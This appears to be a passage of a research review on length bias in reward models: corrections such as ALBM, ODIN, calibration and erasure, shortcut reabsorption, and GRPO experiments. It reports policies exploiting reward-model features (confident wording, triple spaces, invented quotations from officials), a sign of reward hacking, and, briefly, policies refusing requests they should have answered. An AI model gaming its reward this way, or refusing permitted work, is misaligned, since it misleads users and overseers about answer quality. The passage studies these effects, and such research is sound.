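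Extra information doesn't always give users more of what they need. When GPT-4 judged two answers to a question about whether a tweet was offensive, it chose a long, redundant answer over a concise one that people preferred. Hu and colleagues also assume that the split is additive, but their experiments show only that each part affects the win rate.

### Restoring length where the prompt calls for it

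How much detail people want depends on the question. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, contrast "Explain to me like I'm five", where users tend to want a fuller answer, with a question about what makes garlic spicy, where they want a direct one. Their method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM), borrows ODIN's two heads but keeps the length head after training. It adds a third head, which reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

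score = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score

Suppose a reward model multiplies an answer's length score by a weight that depends on the prompt, then adds the quality score. A short answer has a quality score of 1.0 and a length score of 0.2, and a long answer has 0.8 and 0.9. If the weight is 0.8, the long answer gets the higher reward, 1.52 to 1.16. If the weight is 0.1, the short answer does, 1.02 to 0.89. The ordinary ranking loss trains the weights, so nobody has to label prompts as needing long or short answers.

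Bu and colleagues trained reward models based on Vicuna-7B on WebGPT. They compared ALBM with ODIN and with Singhal and colleagues' rebalancing of the data, both of which treat length the same way for every prompt. The last two columns show accuracy on datasets absent from training:

| Reward model | WebGPT, all pairs | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter | Stack (technical questions) | Anthropic dialogues |
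|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% | 60.7% | 63.4% |
| Rebalanced data | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% | 54.2% | 63.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 59.1% | 65.1% |

The two uniform corrections gained about 25 points where people had preferred the shorter answer and lost about 25 where they had preferred the longer one. Bu and colleagues call the pairs with a longer winner "length-sensitive" and conclude that uniform correction fails on queries where length matters. But they sorted the pairs only by which answer won, not by what the query needed. A long answer may have won because it was accurate, and any method that weakens a preference for length will misjudge some of these pairs. On overall accuracy, which is a fairer comparison, ALBM beat ODIN by five points and the ordinary model by one. But the ordinary model was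 ahead on two other base models, by 64.5% to 63.3% with LLaMA-3-8B and by 63.3% to 62.9% with Vicuna-13B.

On unfamiliar data, the reward model lost about six points on Stack and gained nothing on the dialogues when length was removed uniformly. With ALBM, it lost less than two points on Stack and gained almost two on the dialogues. Some of the loss on Stack may only be lost agreement with voters who overvalue long answers. Still, these results give no sign that removing length improves a reward model's judgments in new domains.

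The best evidence that ALBM adapts to the question comes from a test on four categories of forum questions, such as baking and legal advice. Bu and colleagues lengthened one answer in each pair, shortened the other, and measured how much accuracy depended on which answer they had lengthened. ALBM's dependence on length matched how people's preferences varied across categories more closely than ODIN's did.

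The policy results are less certain. GPT-4o compared answers from the ALBM and ODIN policies with the ordinary policy's. ALBM's policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, with the rest tied, although its answers were shorter (228 tokens compared with 261). ODIN's policy won 28% and lost 31%. All the published rates for the two halves of the test set are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 prompts in each half. With so few prompts, ALBM's lead could easily be chance.

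A milder correction may do no harm. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) lowered the correlation between score and length on RM-Bench from 0.53 to 0.47 and reports no loss in the policy's reasoning and knowledge. But most of the dependence on length remained, so this result is little evidence about the effect of removing all of it.

### Recent reward models that penalize long answers

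Developers of recent reward models have curated their training data to discourage verbosity, and some may have overcorrected. The evidence comes from the GSM8K solutions that Fein and colleagues used to test length erasure. Incorrect solutions averaged 184 words, concise correct ones 171, and wordy correct ones 477. Because the incorrect and concise correct solutions are similar in length, comparing them tests a model's mathematical judgement. Replacing the concise solutions with the wordy ones then shows how much length affects that judgement.

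The older DeBERTa model favoured long answers, but the four newer models were biased against them. Making the correct solution wordy raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's rate of choosing the incorrect one from 19% to 44%. For the three Skywork models, the rate rose by 8 to 14 points. All four still chose the correct solution more often than not.

Reward models may be right to penalize wordiness somewhat. The rewriter was told to add context and make solutions at least two to three times as long, which few readers would want for a grade-school math problem. But a padded correct solution is still better than a wrong one. Mistakes introduced by the rewriter probably explain little of the lost accuracy, since erasing the length direction restored most of it in three of the four models.

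Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the data curation. That is plausible, but they did not compare models trained with and without the curation, and DeBERTa also differs from the other models in size and architecture.

### Why deletion can hurt even when the shortcut adds no information

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that removing a shortcut can make a model less accurate even when the model sees everything relevant about an answer's content and the training labels contain no errors. Earlier work had explained such losses by arguing that the remaining features were too noisy to replace the shortcut or that the removal damaged them. Both explanations are relevant to reward models, but the loss Khani and Liang describe can occur without either problem.

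They study linear models with fewer training examples than features, where many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. They assume training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent tends to do. Deleting a shortcut changes which set training picks.

To restate their example in terms of answers, suppose an answer's true quality is 2 × facts + 2 × examples. Its length is facts + 2 × examples, because an example takes twice as many words as a fact. The only training answer has one fact and no examples, so its length is 1 and its quality is 2.

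A reward model that cannot use length gives facts a weight of 2. The training answer contains no examples, so the model gives examples a weight of 0. A model that can use length gives facts and length a weight of 1 each, which fits the training answer equally well with a smaller sum of squared weights (2 instead of 4). Both models then score a new answer that has one example, no facts, a length of 2 and a true quality of 2. The model with length correctly predicts 2, and the model without it predicts 0.

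This success depends on luck. If an example took five times as many words as a fact, the model with length would predict 5, and deleting length would reduce the error. Suppose instead that careful editing adds 2 points of quality and removes 2 units of length. The implied weight on editing is then −2 in the model with length and 0 in the model without it, while the true value is 2. Deleting length would hurt on prompts where the answers differ in their examples and help where they differ in their editing.

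Khani and Liang also prove that the relation between the shortcut and the label is not enough to tell whether deletion will help, even if the two are independent in both the training and the test data. The effect of deletion depends on whether the relation between length and quality stays the same in the parts of the data that training did not cover. Rebalancing the comparisons by length does not guarantee this.

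They found similar effects in a small neural network trained on 1,000 photographs to detect whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the shortcut:

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
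| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |

The overall loss of one point combines a gain of 26 points in one group with a loss of 11 in another. For reward models, the groups might be types of request, and a benchmark average could stay nearly unchanged despite a large loss on one type, as happened with Wang and colleagues' harmless questions.

The effect may be smaller in reward models, which start from pretrained language models and train on tens of thousands of comparisons. In a separate experiment with handwritten digits, Khani and Liang found that the gap between models with and without the shortcut shrank with more training data. But a large preference dataset can still contain few examples of a particular kind of request.

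Khani and Liang also propose a remedy. A model that uses the earrings feature labels 50,000 new photographs, and a model without the feature trains on both those labels and the original ones. This raised overall accuracy from 82.5% to 83.2% without restoring the feature. The same approach would be riskier for length, because in their linear theory the new model reproduces the old one's predictions exactly, so it would keep an unjustified preference for long answers along with any useful information.

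### Independence overall or at fixed content?

A developer who wants to remove length from a reward model has to choose between two targets. Under overall independence, long and short answers get the same score on average. Under independence at fixed content, an answer's score stays the same when only its length changes. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes a similar ambiguity in the term "spurious correlation", which some researchers apply to any simple correlation between an input feature and a label, and others only to correlations with no direct causal explanation.

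ODIN and calibration aim for overall independence, while counterfactual ties aim for independence at fixed content. So do Fein and colleagues, who want correctness held constant when they measure the effect of length. The two targets conflict whenever longer answers really are better on average. In a simple linear case,

overall slope = value of the content that usually comes with extra length + slope at fixed content

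Suppose each additional 100 words usually adds useful content worth 0.3 points. A reward model that judged only content would then give longer answers 0.3 points more per 100 words on average, and would appear biased towards length. Removing this trend requires deducting 0.3 points per 100 words, regardless of content. Padding would therefore lower an answer's score, and a longer answer with the usual amount of extra content would get no credit for it.

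This may be why the newer models look biased in opposite directions on different tests. Their scores rise with length on RewardBench 2, with rank correlations from 0.27 to 0.47, yet they penalize wordy mathematics. In the example above, a slope of −0.1 at fixed content would give an overall slope of 0.2, which fits both observations. A developer who saw only the overall slope would subtract another 0.2, which would change the slope at fixed content to −0.3 and triple the penalty. But the RewardBench 2 correlations pool different prompts, so they are not enough to confirm this explanation.

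Lamparth and colleagues found that trying to make reward independent of a feature overall can produce different errors on different tasks. After Huang and colleagues' calibration, all four newer models favoured shorter answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, while all five models favoured longer answers on GSM8K.

In most cases, it is better to make the reward independent of length among responses with the same content than across all responses, because this removes the effect of length without removing credit for what the extra words contain. It is also much harder to check. Checking independence across all responses requires only scores and token counts, but checking it at fixed content requires rewrites that change only length, and language models often change other things when they rewrite. Lamparth and colleagues note that existing corrections act on a whole feature such as length, and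 that separating its useful and spurious parts would require interventions, trusted labels or further assumptions.

Even a reward model that met this target perfectly would not penalize padding, which many users would rather not read. A small deduction for padding is reasonable as long as it never makes a wrong answer score higher than a right one. Making reward independent of length overall is easier to defend when the developer has good reason to believe longer answers are no better on average, which is more likely for arithmetic than for open-ended advice.

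## Why can removing one shortcut make a model rely more on another?

Removing length from a reward model can make some of its other features matter more, whichever kind of independence the developer aims for. This can happen inside the model in two ways, before anyone optimizes a policy against it. In reabsorption, retraining gives another feature some of the weight that length used to have. In loss of accidental support, the other weights stay the same, but length had been outweighing another feature's mistakes, and those mistakes now decide the ranking.

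### Reabsorption during retraining

Suppose a linear model predicts an answer's rating from its length and its confidence, with all three variables rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The rating has a correlation of 0.5 with length and 0.4 with confidence, and length and confidence have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The weights that minimize the average squared error are

weight on length = (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.4

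weight on confidence = (0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.2

Confidence gets a weight of 0.2 because length already accounts for part of its correlation with the rating. If the developer deletes length and refits the model, the weight on confidence doubles to 0.4. If the developer instead keeps the fitted model and subtracts the length term from its scores, the weight on confidence stays at 0.2.

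With more features, each remaining one gains

change in weight = removed weight × the feature's coefficient in a regression that predicts length from all the remaining features

Here the weight on confidence rises by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Quality can gain weight in the same way. If length has a correlation of 0.3 with quality and 0.5 with confidence, and quality and confidence are uncorrelated, deleting a length weight of 0.4 adds 0.12 to the weight on quality and 0.20 to the weight on confidence. In Khani and Liang's example, deleting length raised the weight on facts from 1 to its true value of 2. The weight on confidence can also fall if short answers tend to sound more confident. With a correlation of −0.5, deleting length would lower it from 0.87 to 0.4.

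Retraining that weakens the preference for length without removing it increases reliance on confidence proportionately. In the original example, the best weight on confidence rises by 0.05 for every 0.1 taken off the length weight. It keeps rising if retraining overcorrects and makes the length weight negative, reaching 0.5 when the length weight is −0.2.

How much reabsorption can occur also depends on the developer's target. Counterfactual ties aim for independence at fixed content, which means a length weight of zero, the same as deleting length and refitting. This leaves more room for reabsorption than the target of ODIN and bias fitting, which is a score uncorrelated with length. In the example, the best uncorrelated score is 0.2 × confidence − 0.1 × length. The weight on confidence does not increase, because the model cannot use confidence as a stand-in for length, but length itself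 receives a small penalty.

Reward models use a logistic loss rather than squared error, which makes a remaining shortcut somewhat less likely to take over the weight of a removed one. Two features can be correlated only because both predict the label, and in the simplest logistic models this isn't enough for one to take over the other's weight. They must also be correlated among answers with the same label, for instance if long answers tend to be confident even among those that annotators rejected. This is probably common in text. In He and colleagues' examples, adding features such as polished language to an answer usually made it longer.

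There is little direct evidence of reabsorption in neural networks. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained image models on pictures in which the background, a watermark or both could serve as shortcuts, then tested them on pictures with misleading cues. Models trained with both cues did better than those trained with only the background cue, which suggests that the watermark had somewhat reduced reliance on the background. Removing the watermark might therefore increase that reliance again, but the researchers inferred this without measuring it.

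### Loss of accidental support

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works out when a model can get worse even though none of its remaining weights has changed. The theory concerns a linear classifier with one genuine cue, called the core, and several shortcuts. Each cue points to either the right label or the wrong one. Its influence on the decision, its salience, depends on how often it is right in the training data:

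salience = log(reliability / (1 − reliability))

The classifier's decision for a group of examples depends on which shortcuts mislead in that group. When the core points the right way,

margin = core salience + saliences of shortcuts that point the right way − saliences of shortcuts that mislead

The classifier is right if the margin is above zero. A shortcut that the developer has removed drops out of the sum.

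The rule is easy to restate for comparisons between two answers. Suppose quality, length and confidence each favour one of the answers, and agree with the annotator 85%, 95% and 90% of the time. Their saliences are 1.735, 2.944 and 2.197. These are the margins when quality favours the right answer:

| Removed | Neither shortcut misleads | Only length misleads | Only confidence misleads | Both mislead |
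|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.88 | 0.99 | 2.48 | −3.41 |
| Length | 3.93 | 3.93 | −0.46 | −0.46 |
| Confidence | 4.68 | −1.21 | 4.68 | −1.21 |
| Both | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

When confidence is the only misleading feature, the original model chooses correctly because quality and length together outweigh confidence. Removing length lowers the margin by 2.944, from 2.48 to −0.46, so the model picks the wrong answer. Its weight on confidence is unchanged, but confidence now outweighs quality in every comparison, so the model always chooses the more confident answer. Removing confidence as well makes the model correct in every group.

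A developer who tested these models only on new data like the training data would draw the opposite conclusion. On that data, the original model agrees with the annotator 97.4% of the time, compared with 90% for the model without the length shortcut and 85% for the model without either shortcut.

Alavi also shows that accuracy on the worst group never falls as a developer removes more shortcuts. Every remaining shortcut misleads in that group, so each removal leaves one fewer working against the core. In the table, removing length raises the lowest margin from −3.41 to −0.46, and removing confidence as well raises it to 1.73. Other groups can get worse in the process, and worst-group accuracy may not improve until the lowest margin passes zero.

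A developer doesn't always have to remove every shortcut, only enough of them that the salience of the core feature, quality, exceeds the combined salience of those that remain. If quality agreed with the annotator 95% of the time, its salience would be 2.944, and removing length alone would let the model get every group right. Removing the most salient shortcuts first reaches this point with the fewest removals.

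Shortcuts in real preference data are much weaker than in this example. If the longer answer wins 60% of the time, length has a salience of 0.41. If confidence is equally reliable and quality agrees with the annotator 65% of the time, confidence also has a salience of 0.41 and quality has 0.62. Removing length then lowers the margin from 0.62 to 0.21 on pairs where only confidence misleads, so the model still chooses correctly. This is reassuring only if the trained model relies on each cue in proportion to its reliability, which Singhal and colleagues' reward models did not.

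The margin rule assumes that the model is linear and that, once the label is known, whether one cue misleads is independent of whether another does. Because of this independence, the remaining shortcuts gain no weight from reabsorption. The saliences above also assume unlimited data. For noiseless data, Alavi derives the same rule but bases salience on the size of each feature.

The theory assumes that the developer edits every training example so that the removed shortcut becomes random. In simulations that met this condition, 98.4% of the predicted losses occurred. When Alavi edited only half the examples, the shortcuts kept some of their weight and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Counterfactual training for reward models often keeps the original comparisons in the data, so it is closer to editing half the examples.

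Alavi discloses that AI tools helped draft the paper's proofs. The margin rule for unlimited data is easy to check by hand because it only adds the log odds from independent cues.

### Evidence from image classifiers

The effect was known in image classification before there was a theory of it. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset made by pasting cars onto backgrounds and placing another object beside each car. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the car's type 95% of the time, so a sedan usually appears in a place such as an alley, next to an object such as a fire hydrant.

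They tried to correct these shortcuts with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), a training method that gives more weight to the groups of examples on which the model does worst. The method needs labels that show which group each picture belongs to, so the researchers could choose which shortcuts it knew about. The last three columns show how many percentage points accuracy falls below its ordinary level when the cues mislead:

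| Shortcuts labelled | Ordinary accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Correcting one shortcut more than doubled the damage from the other, but the loss when both shortcuts misled the model shrank, as the margin rule predicts for the worst group. Li and colleagues ran four correction methods with labels for one shortcut at a time, and this loss shrank in all eight cases.

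We can't tell from the figures whether the network gave more weight to the object or just lost the background's support, because either would widen the same gap. The effect may depend on which part of the network is retrained. Among methods given background labels, one that retrained only the last layer increased the loss from misleading objects by about 2 points, while the three that retrained the whole network increased it by 16 to 25 points. But the last-layer method also did less to correct the background shortcut.

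The evidence from natural photographs is weaker. Many pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, carry a watermark. When Li and colleagues stamped a watermark on the test pictures, accuracy on cartons rose by 30 points for a standard classifier and by 36 points for one whose training was designed to reduce reliance on texture. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons, so the six-point difference amounts to three pictures.

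Alavi later tested the margin rule on deep networks. In the most controlled experiment, a network learned to tell cats from dogs in small pictures with four planted shortcuts: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut agreed with the label 95% of the time. Alavi trained networks with every combination of shortcuts removed and tested each network on all 16 combinations of misleading and helpful shortcuts. About 73% of the changes in accuracy were statistically significant, and 97.6% of those were in the direction predicted from the margin rule. Removing a helpful shortcut while another still misled the network lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average.

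Removing all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 70.9%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary test pictures from 99.2% to 73.0%. Contrary to prediction, further removals also lowered accuracy by 8.5 points in groups where every misleading shortcut was already gone. Alavi attributes this drop to pictures where the network misidentified the animal itself but had still given the right answer because of a helpful shortcut.

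In another version of the experiment, Alavi removed four of eight shortcuts. Average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3% in groups where only the other four could mislead the network. Learning to ignore some shortcuts evidently did not help the network ignore the rest.

The side effects were much smaller for a pretrained network that classified photographs of birds. The background agreed with the label 95% of the time and a watermark 90% of the time, the same reliabilities as for length and confidence above. Removing the background shortcut lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Removing the watermark shortcut lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Where both were misleading, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% after removing the background shortcut, 85.8% after removing the watermark shortcut and 98.2%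 after removing both. This network could recognize the birds well without the shortcuts, so it depended less on one to counteract the other. Reward models also start from pretrained networks, so this is the more relevant of the image experiments.

An experiment with text is closer to reward modeling but harder to interpret. Alavi trained a small language model, BERT, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes reliance on overlapping words. An automated method added one kind of rewrite at a time to the training data. The first kind, which made the second sentence wordier, lowered accuracy on HANS from 59.0% to 56.6%. With six kinds, accuracy reached 62.3%. But each addition also came with more training. When the model trained on all 12 kinds from the start, tripling the training steps raised accuracy from 59.4% to at least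 63.3%, so the later recovery may have had little to do with removing more shortcuts.

### How wrongly accepted edits make things worse

Developers who train on edited examples usually rely on an automatic filter to reject edits that change the content. Alavi calls an edit a false accept if it changes the content but passes the filter, leaving the example with a label that is no longer right. For example, a rewrite meant to change only an answer's length might introduce a mistake that the filter misses.

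False accepts make the core seem less reliable than it is, which helps any shortcut that remains. In the theory for unlimited data, the largest share of false accepts that still leaves every group correct is

tolerance = (p − q) / (2p − 1)

where p is the reliability of the core. If one shortcut remains, q is its reliability, and if none remains, q is 0.5. Suppose quality has a reliability of 95% and the developer has removed length but not confidence, which has a reliability of 90%. The tolerance is 0.05 / 0.9, or about 5.6%. Removing confidence as well raises it to 50%.

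A single false accept can make a model that fits noiseless data perfectly rely entirely on the remaining shortcut. Suppose that shortcut agrees with the label in every training example, including the false accept, where the core contradicts the label. Only the shortcut fits every example, so a model trained to fit them all with the widest possible margin can give the core no weight. In one of Alavi's simulations, one false accept among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps.

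Preference data are much less clean than this, and even one genuine example in which the remaining shortcut misleads restores some weight to the core feature. Penalizing large weights also helped in the simulations. Reward models are therefore more likely to be at risk from a steady share of faulty rewrites than from a single one.

In the bird photographs, Alavi created false accepts by pasting in a bird of the other class and keeping the label. With only the background shortcut removed, a 5% share of false accepts cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. With both shortcuts removed, accuracy was still 85.9% at a 10% share, and 96.9% without the loss term that trains the network to give the same output before and after an edit. Counterfactual ties impose much the same constraint on a reward model, so they may be similarly sensitive to faulty rewrites.

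The theory overestimated how many false accepts the bird classifier could tolerate. Alavi had predicted limits of 10% with one shortcut removed and 50% with both. Adjusting for the unequal numbers of the two kinds of bird, after the results were known, lowered these limits to 3% and 21%, which fit the data better. To use such limits, a developer needs to know how many faulty rewrites get past the filter. A low rejection rate, like that of Kim and colleagues' filter, does not show this.

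### Which corrections are affected

Reabsorption requires retraining, because the network has to learn a substitute for the removed shortcut. Calibration and erasure just before the reward head don't retrain the network, so it can't learn one. It can when trained with counterfactual pairs, Liu and colleagues' off-topic pairs, or Wang and colleagues' reweighting. ODIN and bias fitting also train the network, but their penalties should discourage it from using features that stand in for length. However, the penalties can miss a preference for length among responses to the same prompt.

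Any correction that works can cause a loss of accidental support, because it removes the shortcut's contribution. After Fein and colleagues erased the length direction from their DeBERTa model, it did no better than chance on wordy correct solutions, which shows how much support a shortcut can provide. The experiment doesn't show which features determined the ranking afterwards.

The experiments by Li and colleagues and Alavi all used classifiers, so we can infer little about reward models from the size of their effects. The margin rule does apply to the simple case of a linear reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, because that model is a logistic classifier of the difference between two answers. But in UrbanCars and most of Alavi's image experiments, the shortcuts were independent of each other given the label, which limited how much reabsorption could occur. Length, confidence,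 jargon and formatting often occur together in text, so a retrained reward model may be more prone to reabsorption than these classifiers were.

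## Does a policy trained on the corrected reward exploit a different feature?

Reabsorption and loss of accidental support change how a reward model ranks existing answers, but optimization also changes the answers. A policy in training writes new ones at every step, and whatever raised the score in one batch becomes more common in the next. If a correction stops length from raising the score, the policy drifts towards other features that still raise it, even if the reward model gives those features the same weight as before.

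### How optimization finds the next feature

The main training experiments on this question use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. Each training step has three parts:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. The reward model scores them, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average score.
3. An update to the policy's weights makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

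Suppose one answer in a group of four opens with a confident phrase, and the reward model gives half a point for it. The phrase raises that answer's advantage by 0.375 and lowers each of the others by 0.125. Training then makes the phrase slightly more common, so it appears in more groups and is reinforced more often. Even a phrase that was rare at first can spread this way until nearly every answer has it and it no longer affects the advantages.

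The original form of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) omits this step. The division can increase the effect of the features that remain after a correction. Suppose that differences in length contribute a variance of 3 to a group's scores, and independent differences in confidence contribute 1. The standard deviation is 2, so a point earned by sounding confident adds about half a unit of advantage. If a correction removes the contribution from length, the standard deviation falls to 1 and the same point adds a full unit.

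How far the policy moves also depends on which features occur together in its own answers. Lamparth and colleagues work out a simple case in which the score is a weighted sum of features and the starting policy's answers vary normally in each. If length and confidence are the only two features and both have a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy's average confidence changes by

change in confidence = (weight on confidence + weight on length × correlation of length and confidence) / β

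where β is the weight of the KL penalty. With β = 1 and a weight of 0.3 on confidence, the changes are:

| Weight on length | Long answers hedge more (correlation −0.4) | No correlation | Long answers sound more confident (correlation 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (original bias) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0 (bias removed) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| −0.5 (length penalized) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Removing the preference for length triples the shift towards confidence if long answers tend to hedge, but reduces the shift if they tend to sound confident. Lamparth and colleagues' formal definition of bias substitution covers both cases because it includes any increase or decrease in an off-target shortcut, as long as true quality does not improve. Most readers would take the term to mean only an increase.

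The bottom row shows that penalizing length affects confidence more than removing the preference for length does. Even if the reward model gave confidence no weight, a length weight of −0.5 would raise average confidence by 0.2 when long answers hedge more, because hedges take up words.

Real answers do have correlations of this kind. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than other answers, after accounting for the model and the post. Training a policy to write less might therefore also make it agree with users more. But the link was not reliable when agreement was measured by the same models' separate one-word verdicts on who was at fault.

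### A length penalty that left a policy overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues ran the most direct test of bias substitution in a language model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with GRPO against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five reward models in the erasure experiments. They subtracted a fixed price per token from its score:

reward = reward model's score − λ × number of tokens / 100

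Four policies, each with a different random seed, were trained for 600 steps at each of three values of the length penalty λ (0, 4 and 8). At λ = 8, an extra 50 tokens lowered the reward by four points. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, each group had four answers, and answers in training were limited to 256 tokens.

They then tested the policies on tasks unrelated to the training prompts. On 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test with free-form answers, each policy gave its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. On 1,000 questions from MMLU, it only had to choose a letter. For sycophancy, a simulated user questioned the policy's answers, and the researchers counted how often it gave up a correct one. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals:

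| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Stated confidence, TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| Accuracy, TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| AUC of confidence, TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
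| Accuracy, MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| Correct answers given up | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

Here the AUC measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

With the strongest penalty, answers were 17% shorter than with no penalty. On TriviaQA, the policy became more confident and less accurate, and its confidence predicted less reliably whether it was right. Training with no penalty left all three TriviaQA measures where they started, so GRPO alone did not cause these changes. MMLU accuracy held steady. Sycophancy showed no reliable trend, but it had limited room to increase because the policy already gave up 65% of its correct answers before training.

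The policy became more overconfident, mainly because its accuracy fell. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, with accuracy falling by 15 points and average confidence rising by 4.

Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as harmful bias substitution. Reward models tend to give confident wording higher scores, and a length penalty discourages the hedges that would have made the wording less confident. According to their survey of 30 published corrections, nobody else had measured how confidently an optimized policy's answers were worded.

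### Is a length penalty the same as removing a shortcut?

The experiment provides only limited evidence about removing shortcuts, because the reward model kept whatever preference for length it had. Lamparth and colleagues treat the penalty as a standard correction with a fixed coefficient instead of an estimated one, but the size of the coefficient determines whether a penalty cancels a bias or reverses it.

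The strongest penalty probably reversed the preference for length. The unpenalized policy wrote only 12 more tokens per answer than the starting model, although the 256-token cap may have limited the increase. The policy with λ = 8 wrote 22 fewer than the starting model, so it had learned to write shorter answers. With λ = 4, answers averaged 188 tokens, close to the starting model's 192, so this setting came closest to a length-neutral reward. TriviaQA accuracy at that setting fell only slightly, from 0.56 without the penalty to 0.52, with an interval that includes 0.56, and the AUC hardly changed. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to having only four seeds, and they may be right, since accuracy and confidence both moved in the expected direction. Still, the clear harm appeared only where the penalty had pushed answers well below their original length.

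Brevity itself might also explain the drop in accuracy. A policy trained to save words might answer worse because it leaves out something it needs, whether or not the reward model favors confidence. A loss of reasoning before the answer doesn't explain the drop well, because the TriviaQA test asks for only a guess and a probability, which leaves little text to cut. But the policy might have learned to give incomplete names or to decline difficult questions. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure refusals but consider them an unlikely cause, partly because no rescaling of the stated confidences could produce the drop. That argument rules out a change in how the policy reports confidence, but it doesn't rule out refusals, which would still count as wrong answers. The steady MMLU score doesn't rule out an effect of brevity either, because a one-letter answer can't be shortened.

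The accuracy figure for λ = 8 is also unusually uncertain. Its interval extends about twelve points either way, but sampling 1,000 questions accounts for only about three. The four policies must have differed considerably in accuracy, and some may have lost much more than others. A uniform pull towards confidence would more likely have affected them all similarly.

Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the score depended more on confidence among the trained policy's answers. They suggest regressing the score on stated confidence for answers to the same prompt, with length held constant. Overconfidence could plausibly come from either the reward model, which penalizes hedging, or the length penalty, because hedging adds tokens. Training another policy with the length direction erased from the reward head and no length penalty would have directly tested removing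 the length feature.

The policy could also have exploited many features other than confidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of the same reward model by Wang and co-authors (2026, not the team behind *Patterning in Practice*), who rewrote answers without changing their length. Of the 17 features tested, 10 raised the score although a language model judge rated them negatively. These included triple spaces between words and invented quotations from named officials. The GRPO experiment did not track any of these features, or politeness or formatting.

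A similar penalty may have had nearly the opposite side effect. Lamparth and colleagues describe work by Miao and co-authors (2025), who applied a fixed length penalty while training three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with a different reward model. The policies' win rate still declined late in training, and they remained too cautious, refusing requests they should have answered. Miao and co-authors showed this through examples and did not compare the refusals with those of an unpenalized policy, so the penalty may not have caused them. If it did, developers can't assume that a length penalty will always make a policy more confident.

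### Does the length correction itself hold up under selection?

The correction has to stop a policy from exploiting the original feature before the policy can exploit a different one. Lamparth and colleagues tested whether Huang and colleagues' calibration does this, using the same reward models and best-of-64 selection as in the erasure experiments.

On average, calibration nearly removed the pooled correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval but not the correlation within prompts. The averages hide reversals in individual reward models. Each pair of figures gives the value before and after calibration:

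| Reward model | AlpacaEval: correlation within a prompt | AlpacaEval: win rate after calibration | GSM8K: correlation within a prompt | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 / 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297 / 0.015 | 32.8% / 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 / −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030 / 0.146 | 71.5% / 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 / −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022 / 0.112 | 68.3% / 68.3% |
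| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 / −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 / 0.134 | 71.9% / 71.3% |
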